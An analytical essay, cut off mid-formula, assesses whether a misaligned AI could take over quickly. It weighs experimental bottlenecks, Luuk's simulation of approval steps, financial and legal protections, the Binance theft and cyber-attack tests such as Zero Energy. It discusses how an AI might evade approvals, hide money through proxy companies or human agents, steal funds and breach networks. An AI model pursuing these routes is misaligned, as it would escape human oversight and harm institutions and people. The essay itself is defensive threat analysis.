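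Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *La Agente Óptima* that people searching for a better catalyst spent 34.7 hours reasoning over 160 experiments. An AI agent needed about one hour for the reasoning, but the experiments went only twice as fast. If the faster reasoning accounts for all of that gain, reasoning had taken up roughly half the time. The agent also reasoned less well than the people, concentrating on a narrow range of formulations and making errors that only human inspection caught. The human experts found a more active catalyst.

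The formula treats the slow steps as fixed, and most of the disagreement is about whether they are fixed. In the 24-month example, halving the time for building, testing and approval would save seven and a half months, far more than any further speed-up in thinking would.

### Fodor's case that new weapons take years

In *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* (2022), Fodor answered Yudkowsky and two other writers who expected advanced AI to invent overwhelming weapons quickly. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI emails a laboratory an order for proteins, then gets somebody to mix them into a primitive nanofactory.

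Fodor doubted that science is held back mainly by a shortage of clever researchers. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but progress has not obviously accelerated. Many fields lack the instruments they need to collect more or better data. Several people often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which suggests that discoveries come when the groundwork is ready. Fodor also rejected the comparison with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Go has complete rules and a board that both players can see, but scientists can't learn chemistry through self-play.

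Fodor cited weapons programmes such as the F-35 fighter, which took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford*, which took about ten to build and fit out. Such projects need precision factories, particular materials, repeated tests and skills that people learn only by doing the work. Fodor therefore expected even a very capable AI to need years to build a nanofactory, and longer if it had to hide the equipment, materials and experts. A secret weapon that has to work the first time also needs more testing than one its makers can fix later. He also doubted whether an AI could win loyal followers or keep its money if a government froze it.

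The evidence about papers is weaker than it looks, because ideas have been getting harder to find and progress might have slowed without the extra researchers. The F-35's fifteen years are also a poor guide to the minimum development time, since peacetime programmes lose time to budget disputes and changing requirements. The United States tested an atomic bomb about three years after it set up the Manhattan Project in 1942. But even that project took years, needed more than 100,000 workers, and failed to keep out Soviet spies.

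One reader replied that intelligence can partly substitute for experiments, so a superintelligence might need far fewer tests than people do. An AI could also choose among many possible technologies, and only one would have to be quick to develop. The reader expected the step from human-level AI to swarms of tiny robots to take between a day and five years, and guessed that Fodor would give an overlapping range of three to ten years. The reader gave no worked example of a technology that could go from design to use in a day, but Fodor's examples show only how long large programmes usually take, not how quickly the easiest useful one could be finished.

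### Whether reasoning can replace experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments are a bottleneck. An article on their book's website, *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, illustrates this with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast would cut the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, because choosing the groceries would still take an hour.

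They reply that a fast thinker would work on shortening the slow part. It could look for a quicker test that is just as reliable, or run many rough tests at the same time. It could combine several tests in one complicated experiment and do the extra reasoning needed to separate the results. It could also build a device that works whichever of its best guesses is right. Engineers already do some of this with space probes. Because each mistake is so expensive, they think for longer before launch and pack in as many experiments as they can.

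Choosing experiments well means far fewer are needed. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed laboratories where software picks each experiment and machines carry it out. The median study needed a sixth as many experiments as the comparison method, but that method was usually random selection, and human experts presumably do better than that. If testing took 6 of the 15 slow months in the earlier example, and a sixth as many tests took a sixth as long, the whole project would take about 10 months instead of 15.

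An AI might also find the answer in existing data. The If Anyone Builds It website gives the example of Einstein, whose theory of gravity accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit years before the eclipse observations of 1919 made the theory famous. Reasoning took the place of a new experiment in that case, but it worked because astronomers had already tracked Mercury with great care. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), which considers what would limit science if reasoning became plentiful, Nathan DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, writes that "an unmade measurement is unavailable to a model."

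Simulation has the same limitation. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, argued with readers about whether an AI could design a rocket without testing it. Lee said that every simulation leaves things out, and that only a physical test shows whether those omissions matter. A supplier might also send a part that doesn't match its specification. A reader pointed out that builders don't put up trial skyscrapers to see whether they fall, but rely on past data and get a new design right the first time.

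Engineers can trust their calculations for a new skyscraper because it resembles thousands of existing tall buildings, but a weapon unlike anything that exists has no such record to support the calculations behind it. *Scaling Science* (2026) gives an example from biology. Programs that predict the shapes of proteins still struggle with the flexible parts of antibodies, and designs that pass their checks can fail in the laboratory. Even so, an AI could outmanoeuvre people if it needed few enough tests and could do them quickly enough.

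The speed of testing varies greatly among automated laboratories. In one campaign in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), an AI agent ran 151 experiments in 20.8 hours, or about one every eight minutes, while preparing a magnetic resonance instrument for use. The agent that Möller and colleagues built needed five days for 23 chemistry experiments, in which it raised the yield of a reaction from 30% to 59%. A technician had to confirm where the vials were before the chemistry could begin. In another campaign, the same agent came close to its target but concluded that it probably couldn't get any further with the chemicals it had, and better reasoning could not have supplied different ones.

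Running tests in parallel raises the number of results more than it shortens the wait. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the AI model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find a cheaper way of making proteins. The system ran 36,000 experiments in six months, according to R&D World, and *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that it cut the cost by 40%. But it needed the results of each round to plan the next, and Möller and colleagues count only six rounds, an average of one a month.

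Methods can also improve during a project. According to the If Anyone Builds It website, the Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year plan, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better equipment. The project saved only two years, but a team that had started with the final methods would have finished far sooner, and an AI would start with every method people have developed so far.

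DeBardeleben expects automated laboratories to help most in fields where samples and procedures are standard, and less where research depends on large facilities or rare observations.

Few estimates exist for the technologies that matter most in this argument. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) notes that many people have studied how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has worked out how long a large number of such AIs would take to develop a particular technology, such as nanotechnology. The only public attempt it identifies concerned energy production. Confident claims that a nanofactory would take weeks, or decades, therefore go beyond the evidence.

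An AI may be able to take over without developing new technology, by gaining control of enough existing missiles, power grids and payment systems. Its difficulty would then be getting access to them.

### Luuk's six conditions

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, sets out which of these delays would have to disappear. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, lists six conditions that together would be enough for a fast catastrophe:

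1. A superintelligent AI exists.
2. It either has all the knowledge it needs or lacks some of it.
3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns its knowledge into control over something that can cause a catastrophe.
5. That knowledge and control make it able to bring the catastrophe about.
6. It quickly uses this ability to do harm.

Luuk's argument is about the third and fourth conditions. The third fails if the AI lacks knowledge that it can get only through slow physical experiments. The fourth fails if the AI has to get through approval steps, where an action can't go ahead without the consent of an independent person or system. An AI that already knows enough doesn't need the experiments, so only the approval steps remain in its way.

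Luuk uses "quickly" to mean anything from minutes to a couple of weeks, and counts months as slow. Luuk also says the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a society that blocks one of them closes off this route but may still be vulnerable to others.

### What Luuk simulated

Luuk then built a simulation of an agent searching for useful knowledge. The agent has 100 yes-or-no hypotheses to test, some of which it can test only after it has confirmed others. The value of one hypothesis can depend on which others the agent has accepted. The harder scenarios add 900 worthless hypotheses to the original 100.

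The agent tests one hypothesis at a time. Luuk represents its intelligence by β, the probability that it picks the most valuable hypothesis available instead of picking at random. A test takes 1 unit of time in a digital setting and 100 in a physical one, however intelligent the agent is. In some scenarios, ten hypotheses that many others depend on also need approval, which makes those tests take 20 times as long in the digital setting and 5 times as long in the physical one. Luuk ran each of six scenarios 100 times at five levels of intelligence and measured how long the agent took to make every gain it could.

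If a share r of the available hypotheses is useful, the chance that the agent's next choice is useful is β + (1 − β)r. Dividing this chance for a more intelligent agent by the chance for a less intelligent one gives what Luuk calls the intelligence multiplier:

M = [β_high + (1 − β_high)r] ÷ [β_low + (1 − β_low)r]

M measures how many times sooner the more intelligent agent can expect to find something useful. Luuk gives an ordinary agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one 0.9. If half the hypotheses are useful, M is only about 1.7, because picking at random works well enough. If 5% are useful, M is about 6.2. As useful hypotheses become rarer still, M approaches its upper limit of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9.

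The share of useful hypotheses changes as an agent works through them, so the simulated multipliers differ from these values. The table gives the average times in the four harder scenarios, including for a perfect agent with a β of 1.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Perfect agent | Multiplier, ordinary to superintelligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no approvals | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
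| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical, no approvals | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Even the perfect agent needed 902 units in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Adding approvals to the digital setting cut the superintelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

Luuk also describes a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeoff. Superintelligence is a large advantage only where the search is hard, and in the physical world a hard search usually means slow tests. In an easy digital scenario with no added worthless hypotheses, the superintelligent agent was only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary one. Adding three worthless hypotheses for each real one raised this to 7.5 times, almost entirely by slowing down the ordinary agent.

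### How much the model assumes

The gap between 9.4 and 902 units mostly reflects Luuk's assumption that physical tests take a hundred times as long. The perfect agent needed about nine tests in either setting, which take about 9 units in total at 1 unit each and about 900 at 100 units each.

The units don't correspond to any real length of time either. Nine physical tests would take nine months if each took a month, but about an hour and a quarter at the pace of the magnetic resonance experiments. Whether physical testing rules out a takeover within weeks therefore depends on which tests the AI needs, and the simulation doesn't include that information.

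The ceiling on the multiplier also comes partly from the scoring. Because β stops at 1 and an ordinary agent has 0.1, no AI can be more than ten times as good at choosing tests. If Luuk had given the ordinary agent 0.01, the limit would have been a hundred. Luuk also tested an agent with 0.009, and the superintelligent agent beat it by a factor of 54.5 in the digital setting without approvals. No measurement of human scientists supports choosing 0.1 over 0.01.

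More importantly, β covers only the choice of what to test next. An agent in the simulation can't infer one answer from another or design an experiment that settles several questions at once, though Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to do both. Luuk answers that more informative experiments would reduce the number of tests only by a constant factor, and that a new testing method needs testing too. Both points are fair, but a constant factor of six would cut a year of testing to two months. Luuk also concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that the simulation leaves this out.

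The simulation also leaves out parallel testing. Luuk discusses it separately, arguing that it produces more results without shortening the wait for each one, and that a large programme of experiments needs money and permission. The protein experiments support the first point. But an agent with several laboratories could test independent hypotheses at the same time, so the shortest possible time would be the length of the longest chain of dependent tests. If that chain had three tests, the perfect agent could finish in about 300 units instead of 902. Extra laboratories would also speed up the ordinary agent, and because it wastes many more tests, they could reduce the advantage of intelligence.

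### What approvals do to a fast agent

Approvals slowed the superintelligent agent most in relative terms. In the digital setting, they added about 41 units to its time, raising it almost fivefold from 10.5 units. They added about 56 units to the ordinary agent's time, an increase of about 60%. Amdahl's law applies here too, since a delay that thinking can't shorten makes the largest proportional difference to an agent whose other work takes little time. The superintelligent agent still finished in about a third of the ordinary agent's time.

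Luuk treats each approval as an unavoidable delay. No agent in the simulation can forge an approval, trick the person who gives it or bypass it, which makes approvals look more dependable than they are. Luuk acknowledges this and argues that a well-designed system would require several independent people or devices to agree, so that deceiving one isn't enough. That is a reasonable goal, but it leaves open how many real systems meet it.

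The model also understates the effect of approvals in one respect, because nobody in it ever refuses. A real official can turn down a request or call the police, and a refusal may stop a plan. Waiting for approval also gives people time to notice that something is wrong.

Approvals may become less effective as AI does more work. If agents submit many more requests, the people checking them will either take longer, as code reviewers did at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, or check less carefully. They could use AI to read the requests, which would shorten the delay but leave them relying on another AI's judgement. Luuk adds that the delay gives companies a commercial reason to remove approvals.

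An AI attempting a takeover could also skip some checks that honest researchers need. DeBardeleben argues that scientific results still need an accountable institution behind them, however good the reasoning is. That matters to a laboratory that wants others to rely on its work, but an AI working in secret only needs to be confident enough itself. If 4 of the 15 slow months in the earlier example were approvals and the AI evaded them all, the project would take about 11 months. However, someone might ask why a laboratory was working without a permit.

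### The digital exception

Luuk accepts that the argument about experiments is much weaker when all the tests happen inside a computer. Mathematics shows how fast such work can go. DeBardeleben writes that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts of its results in October 2026. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by one of the company's products. Proving a theorem doesn't by itself give an AI control of anything, but trial and error is also very quick in software, financial systems and computer networks, which people use to control money and machines.

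If a digital system has no effective approval steps, an AI could learn what it needs and gain control within Luuk's two weeks. Luuk's examples include transferring money at machine speed and using stolen login details to reconfigure cloud computers. But the AI still has to reach the system and stay ahead of its defenders. An attacker with a copy of the target's software can practise on it in private as often as it likes, but it can't practise this way against a bank's internal procedures or the habits of its security team. Each failed attempt on the live system might give it away.

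Luuk recommends putting "physics in the loop", or requiring a physical step, such as a hardware key or the agreement of several people through separate channels, before the most dangerous digital actions. A missile that needs two officers to turn their keys already has this kind of protection, but a bank transfer that needs only one person's password doesn't.

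## How money and property are protected

A thief with a stolen password may be able to move money but doesn't become its owner. Ownership depends on many people agreeing who is entitled to something and acting on that agreement. Several of them can still refuse or undo a transfer after the password has worked, so how soon they act affects whether a fast takeover can succeed.

### What ownership consists of

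Registries, courts and police protect homeowners and delivery van owners in much the same way. A bank balance is less tangible because it is a debt that the bank owes its customer, and the bank keeps the record of it.

The table lists the main protections. The speeds are rough ones for rich countries.

| Protection | Private or public | Effect on a loss | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment limits | Private | Prevent it | Seconds |
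| Transaction monitoring | Private, under public rules | Prevents it if the bank holds the payment | Seconds for software, days for staff |
| Identity checks | Private, under public rules | Prevent it | Minutes for a person, weeks for a complicated company |
| Contracts | Private, with courts behind them | Give grounds to refuse or reverse a transfer | At once to refuse, months or years to enforce |
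| Property registries | Mostly public | Prevent unauthorised sales and help reverse them | Days to months |
| Asset freezes | Either | Keep the property where it is | Minutes to days |
| Insurance | Mostly private | Compensates the victim | Weeks to months |
| Courts | Public | Reverse it | Hours for an emergency order, years for a full lawsuit |
| Enforcement by police and bailiffs | Public | Reverses it | Hours to years |

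Monitoring software can flag an odd payment in under a second, but a person usually has to interpret the flag, and an American bank generally has 30 days to report a suspicion to the government.

Lawsuits are even slower. In April 2017, a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led trading programs to swap coins at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and the trader who had profited from them sued. Singapore's highest court ruled in February 2020 that Quoine had broken its contract.

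Insurance compensates the victim without taking anything from the thief, so it does little to stop a takeover except where insurers require better locks.

The slow protections also depend on the courts still working when a case reaches them. An ordinary thief remains subject to the courts for decades, but an AI that expected to control the state within a month could disregard any remedy that takes a year. The protections that matter against a fast takeover are therefore payment blocks, freezes and emergency orders.

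### Following a large sum

Suppose a company that takes its instructions from an AI wants to spend $500 million on a factory site, machines and staff.

If the company earned the money, its customers signed contracts, and its accountants and the tax office can match each payment to an invoice, so nobody has a reason to object. A victim of theft, however, will ask banks and the police to trace the money.

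The company then needs a bank account to hold the money. Before opening one, the bank's staff have to find out what the business does and which people own or control it. They can refuse to open the account, or close it later if the answers stop making sense.

When thieves transfer stolen money, other people have a chance to stop the transfer. In February 2016, thieves sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 false orders to transfer nearly $1 billion belonging to Bangladesh's central bank. The New York bank blocked 30 of them, worth about $850 million, partly by luck, because the address of one receiving branch contained the word "Jupiter", which also appeared on a sanctions list. About $101 million got through. Banks recovered $20 million after somebody noticed a spelling mistake, and the other $81 million reached the Philippines.

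Spending money is harder than moving it, because the seller has to agree. The buyer of a factory site needs an owner willing to sell, lawyers to check the title and an official to register the change of ownership, and in many countries the government can review a foreign purchase of sensitive land. Some machines have only one supplier. The Dutch company ASML makes all the equipment that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. It sells to a handful of manufacturers it knows well, so an unknown buyer with $500 million would not get a machine just by offering to pay in full. ASML's engineers also install and maintain the machines, and the Dutch government has to license exports.

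Staff have to agree too, and they can change their minds. An engineer who discovers that her wages come from a theft can resign or call the police.

Money depends on other people's cooperation. It works because banks honour balances and strangers accept payment, and either can refuse. A frozen bank balance is useless immediately, whereas a tank or a power station still works after its owner has lost everybody's goodwill, at least until it needs fuel or repairs.

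Bank staff ask who the customer is and where the money came from, but they rarely ask who or what makes the customer's decisions. A company with real customers and human directors would pass almost every check described here even if an AI chose what the company bought.

### The Binance theft of October 2026

Binance is the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, a company that trades and stores digital coins for customers. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from it, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

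The attackers spent five months preparing to take coins from Binance, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). In June, an engineer on the team responsible for the company's wallets (the accounts that hold coins) downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance found the infection, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but by then the attackers knew what he did and who his colleagues were. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, and interviewed him several times for a post at a company that didn't exist. The coding test they sent him contained malicious software. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. They waited nine days before taking any coins.

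The institutional objection depends on guards noticing an attempt and responding in time. Binance noticed the first break-in and handled it competently, but treated the attack as finished when it was only beginning. It also had a good record of catching ordinary fraud, and reported that its improved detection had blocked $10.53 billion between 2025 and early 2026.

AI seems to have played a limited part in the theft. Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, followed the stolen coins and found no evidence that AI agents were making the decisions, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026). The theft is therefore better evidence of what a skilled human team can do than of an AI's limits. A more capable attacker might have needed less than five months, although the attackers probably spent some of that time waiting for the right employee to make a mistake or want a new job.

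Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI and the Secret Service blamed the theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and asked private companies to block its transactions. Two tracing firms, TRM Labs and Chainalysis, reached the same conclusion. North Korea denies the accusation, and no court has tested it.

Once the theft began, the thieves and the guards both moved quickly. The times below come from The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) and American officials.

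| Time since the theft began | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | The thieves had taken coins called XRP worth about $296 million |
| About 25 minutes | They had taken most of the $6.3 billion |
| About 1 hour | Two private companies, Tether and Circle, froze about $1.8 billion |
| About 2 hours | Two more companies froze smaller sums |
| Nearly 4 hours | The thieves made their last transfer |
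| About 4 hours | A committee that oversees one network took back about $30 million |
| 2 days | The FBI publicly blamed North Korea |
| 2 weeks | The Justice Department announced court authority to seize or restrain $1.2 billion |
| 25 days | It announced court action to take permanent ownership of over $1.1 billion |

Tether and Circle issue stablecoins, tokens they promise to exchange for dollars, and they can block any wallet that holds their tokens. They had frozen over $2.38 billion by the end of the day, according to Reuters' *Tether, Circle freeze $2.38 billion after Binance reports security incident* (2026). Bitcoin has no issuer, so nobody could freeze stolen bitcoin. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* put the attacker's remaining holdings at about $2.4 billion, with about $2.7 billion frozen.

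That means companies stopped about 42% of the money within hours. After a $1.5 billion theft from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025, they had stopped about 3% several weeks later. Novaknown attributes the difference to what the thieves took, since the Bybit haul was almost entirely ether, another coin without an issuer. An institution's speed therefore matters only when someone has the power to stop the money.

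Binance suspended withdrawals to stop the theft, but the thieves had already given themselves standing permission to move coins outside the normal withdrawal process. Staff had to work out how to revoke that permission while the theft continued. The suspension also hurt honest customers who had borrowed money to trade, because they couldn't add funds to protect their positions and lost them. Institutions hesitate to order a wide freeze partly because they know it harms bystanders.

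### How much came back

Freezing stolen money is only the first step in recovering it. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that the government had helped to freeze, seize "and/or" return over $2.9 billion by 23 November, but it doesn't break down the total. Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026) explains that the published figures can't simply be added up, because an issuer may freeze some coins, a court may then restrain the same coins, and prosecutors may later ask to take ownership of them. The $1.17 billion in the court action was already part of the earlier total.

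After a seizure, a judge normally decides who has a legitimate claim, as Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) describes. The state also needs private help to carry out the decision. Circle, for example, has agreed to replace the frozen tokens with new ones if prosecutors win.

Customers didn't have to wait for any of this to be compensated. Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist* reports that Binance said on 12 November it had replaced all the stolen assets. This compensation took nothing back from the thieves.

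Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports that on 22 November about $2.35 billion of the unfrozen money was still in wallets linked to the attack. Subtracting this and the $2.9 billion from the total leaves about $1 billion. This remainder is approximate because the figures come from different counts, but it suggests that the thieves had hidden about a sixth of the stolen money more than three weeks after taking it. They also lost about $119 million by trading hastily at bad prices, according to an analysis that Novaknown cites.

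In EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026), Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said that recovering more of the stolen funds depended on finding them at exchanges in time. An AI trying to take over within weeks would have to spend stolen coins while people were still looking for them, whereas a government that steals can leave coins untouched for years until the search dies down.

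### What $6.3 billion would buy

The largest cryptocurrency theft in history would have paid for less than a third of an advanced chip factory, which costs about $20 billion and takes years to build. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put American military spending in 2024 at $997 billion, or about $2.7 billion a day. The stolen money would have covered a little over two days of that, or about four weeks of Britain's military spending, which was about $82 billion.

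Anyone hoping to match a large state's resources by stealing would need to repeat the Binance theft dozens of times, against exchanges and banks that knew about the earlier thefts. An AI could attempt several thefts at once, before its victims could learn from each other, but that would make a general freeze more likely.

The sum looks much larger next to wages. At $100,000 per person, $6.3 billion would employ 63,000 people for a year, and the $1 billion that could no longer be traced would employ 10,000. Money on this scale could matter a great deal to an AI trying to influence the people who run existing factories and weapons rather than build its own, though its employees would still have to be willing to do what it asked.

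### What the law lets an AI own or sign

No major legal system treats an AI as a legal person. Legal persons, which include humans and companies, can own property, make contracts in their own names and go to court. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that expressly deny AI this status.

An AI can nevertheless carry out the acts that make a contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every American state has adopted, two programs can make a contract that binds the people or companies using them, even if no person looked at the terms. Air Canada tried to avoid this kind of responsibility in a small Canadian case in 2024, after its website's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay.

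An AI can therefore spend large amounts lawfully, but only with authority from somebody who can take it away again.

A company could hold assets on an AI's behalf. Britain requires every company to have at least one human director, and Delaware requires all of a corporation's directors to be human. These directors can follow an AI's advice on every decision as long as they still exercise their own judgement, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether they do. They remain responsible for the result, so a court that wanted to stop the company would have a person to give orders to.

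The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that American law might allow a program to control a limited liability company that has no members. The founder would commit the company to following the program's decisions and then leave. Critics answer that many states dissolve a company that has no members, and that a judge could refuse to recognise the arrangement. The idea appears to be untested in court. Even if it worked, the company would need a bank, suppliers and staff, any of whom could refuse to deal with it.

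A human agent could also hold the assets in their own name. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media, and its creator, Andy Ayrey, looked after the money. An AI in this position depends on its agent's honesty. If the agent keeps the money, the AI can't sue, and the AI's owner might claim the money. The AI could try to reduce the risk of theft by offering the agent more income later or dividing the assets among several agents, but each extra agent is another person who might reveal the arrangement.

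Cryptocurrency is a partial exception, because whoever knows the secret key to a wallet can move the coins in it. An AI with the key can spend the coins without legal title to them or a bank's approval. It still has to find people who will accept the coins, and if they are stablecoins, the issuer can freeze them as easily as anyone else's.

### Earning compared with stealing

The thieves took most of the $6.3 billion in under half an hour, and no lawful business grows that fast. A company that started with $1 million would need between twelve and thirteen doublings to reach that sum. This would take over twelve years if it doubled every year, and just over three years if it doubled every three months, which would be extraordinary.

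But an AI might not start with $1 million. OpenAI's revenue rose from about $3.7 billion in 2024 to about $13 billion in 2025, roughly twice the Binance haul in a single year. The company spent more than it took in, and its managers decided how to spend the money, so the revenue gave its AI models no control over anything. Still, that much money can pass lawfully through a company that sells AI, and an AI that gradually came to make such a company's spending decisions could direct billions without owning any money itself.

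Money obtained lawfully is also more useful than the same amount obtained illegally, because nobody is trying to freeze it, the owner can reinvest it, and suppliers will sign contracts that last for years. However, large purchases attract attention. In the United States, an investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company generally has to disclose it within five business days, and the parties to a large merger usually have to wait 30 days while officials consider whether it would harm competition. These delays are short compared with a takeover that lasts years. The officials who enforce these rules are looking for monopolies and hidden investors, and would not necessarily be concerned that an AI was giving the orders.

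Theft makes most sense for an AI that needs a moderate sum for a short time. If it could spend the money within the hour before the first freeze, on something nobody could take back, later enforcement would make little difference. Few purchases useful for a takeover meet both conditions. Land and heavy machinery take weeks or months to change hands, and they stay where the police can find them. Services delivered immediately come closer.

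Governments can freeze even lawfully owned property once they see its owner as a threat. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia owned the reserves lawfully and had one of the world's largest armies, but it still lost access to the money. The episode supports Christiano's guess that states would confiscate the assets of a firm that came to dominate the economy, and it shows that they can act quickly. However, these governments acted only after an invasion. An AI that worked through a profitable company, paid its taxes and kept its suppliers happy would give them no comparable reason to act until much later, when more people depended on the company and a freeze would do far more damage.

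## How computer systems and computing power are protected

Bank balances and property registers are stored on computers, and computers also control power grids, ports and telephone networks. An AI that controlled enough of these computers might not have to win over the bank staff, lawyers and officials who guard a society's wealth.

A fast takeover is more plausible for computer systems than for any other resource. Breaking into a computer takes no materials or construction, and digital tests are quick, as Luuk accepts. Unlike an outside hacker, an AI already runs on some of the most expensive computers in the world, and its developer may have given it permission to write code, start other programs and use the internet.

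### Five kinds of protection

The table lists the protections in the order in which an intruder would meet them.

| Protection | What it does | Who provides it | Common cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Keeps intruders out | Software makers fix flaws, owners install the fixes and decide who can log in, and AI developers train models to refuse harmful requests | Old systems that nobody updates |
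| Detection | Reveals that somebody has got in | The owner's security team or a firm it hires, and sometimes an outsider | More alarms than people can check |
| Containment | Stops the intruder from going further | The owner, with help from internet and cloud companies | Reluctance to switch off a service that people are using |
| Repair | Removes the weakness | The software maker writes a fix and each owner installs it | Testing the fix and getting owners to install it |
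| Restoration | Brings back lost data and services | The owner, from backup copies | Checking that the backups are complete and safe to use |

Most of the organizations that protect computer systems are private. Government agencies such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issue warnings and advice, but they don't normally install fixes on a company's computers.

Backups help only if the intruder can't reach them, so careful owners keep one copy disconnected from the network. Backups also can't undo every loss. A hospital can restore records an intruder has deleted, but it can't take back the copies the intruder made first. Binance couldn't restore its stolen bitcoin from a backup either.

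AI developers have only recently begun to help prevent hacking. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, so the company also monitors accounts it considers risky. Training a model to refuse such requests mainly protects against people who would misuse it. It offers less protection against a misaligned AI, which might refuse users' requests and still break into systems for its own purposes.

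### The Zero Energy test

The best public evidence on whether AI can get past these preventive measures comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes attacks by three OpenAI models on a simulated company network.

The institute spent five months building the network, which it called Zero Energy. It imitates the computers of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and the NCSC reviewed its design. In earlier tests the institute had deliberately left a weak route for the AI to find. This time it left none, so the models, working without human help, had to find a way in that the designers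 hadn't planned.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations. The older GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

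No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

The cost of an attack matters as much as its success rate, because a low cost would let an AI with a modest budget attack many networks at once. At $168 a run, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attacks. A human team as skilled as the Binance thieves would have to choose its targets much more carefully.

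Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public versions. A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The models had no login details, but they started roughly where an intruder would be after getting through the outer defences. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search. However, the institute describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than the test required.

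### What the missing defenders mean

Zero Energy had automatic security controls, but no security team watched the network or responded to the attack. The test is therefore strong evidence that AI can get past such controls. But the institutional objection depends on people who would try to detect and contain the AI, and the test provides no evidence about how it would cope with them.

In the median run, GPT-6.2 Astra worked for more than 15 hours. A good security team might notice something in that time and disconnect the affected machines, unless the AI could hide what it was doing.

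AI models seem to have improved much less at evading detection than at breaking into systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that tests the security risks of AI models, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra on simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on evading detection. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets, meaning those with the strongest defences. The AI Security Institute considers Zero Energy hardened too, so the two testers may have set different standards.

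A takeover makes evasion harder because it involves many systems. Suppose the owner of each system has a probability d of noticing the intruder in time, and that the owners' chances are independent. The probability that nobody notices in n systems is

(1 − d)^n

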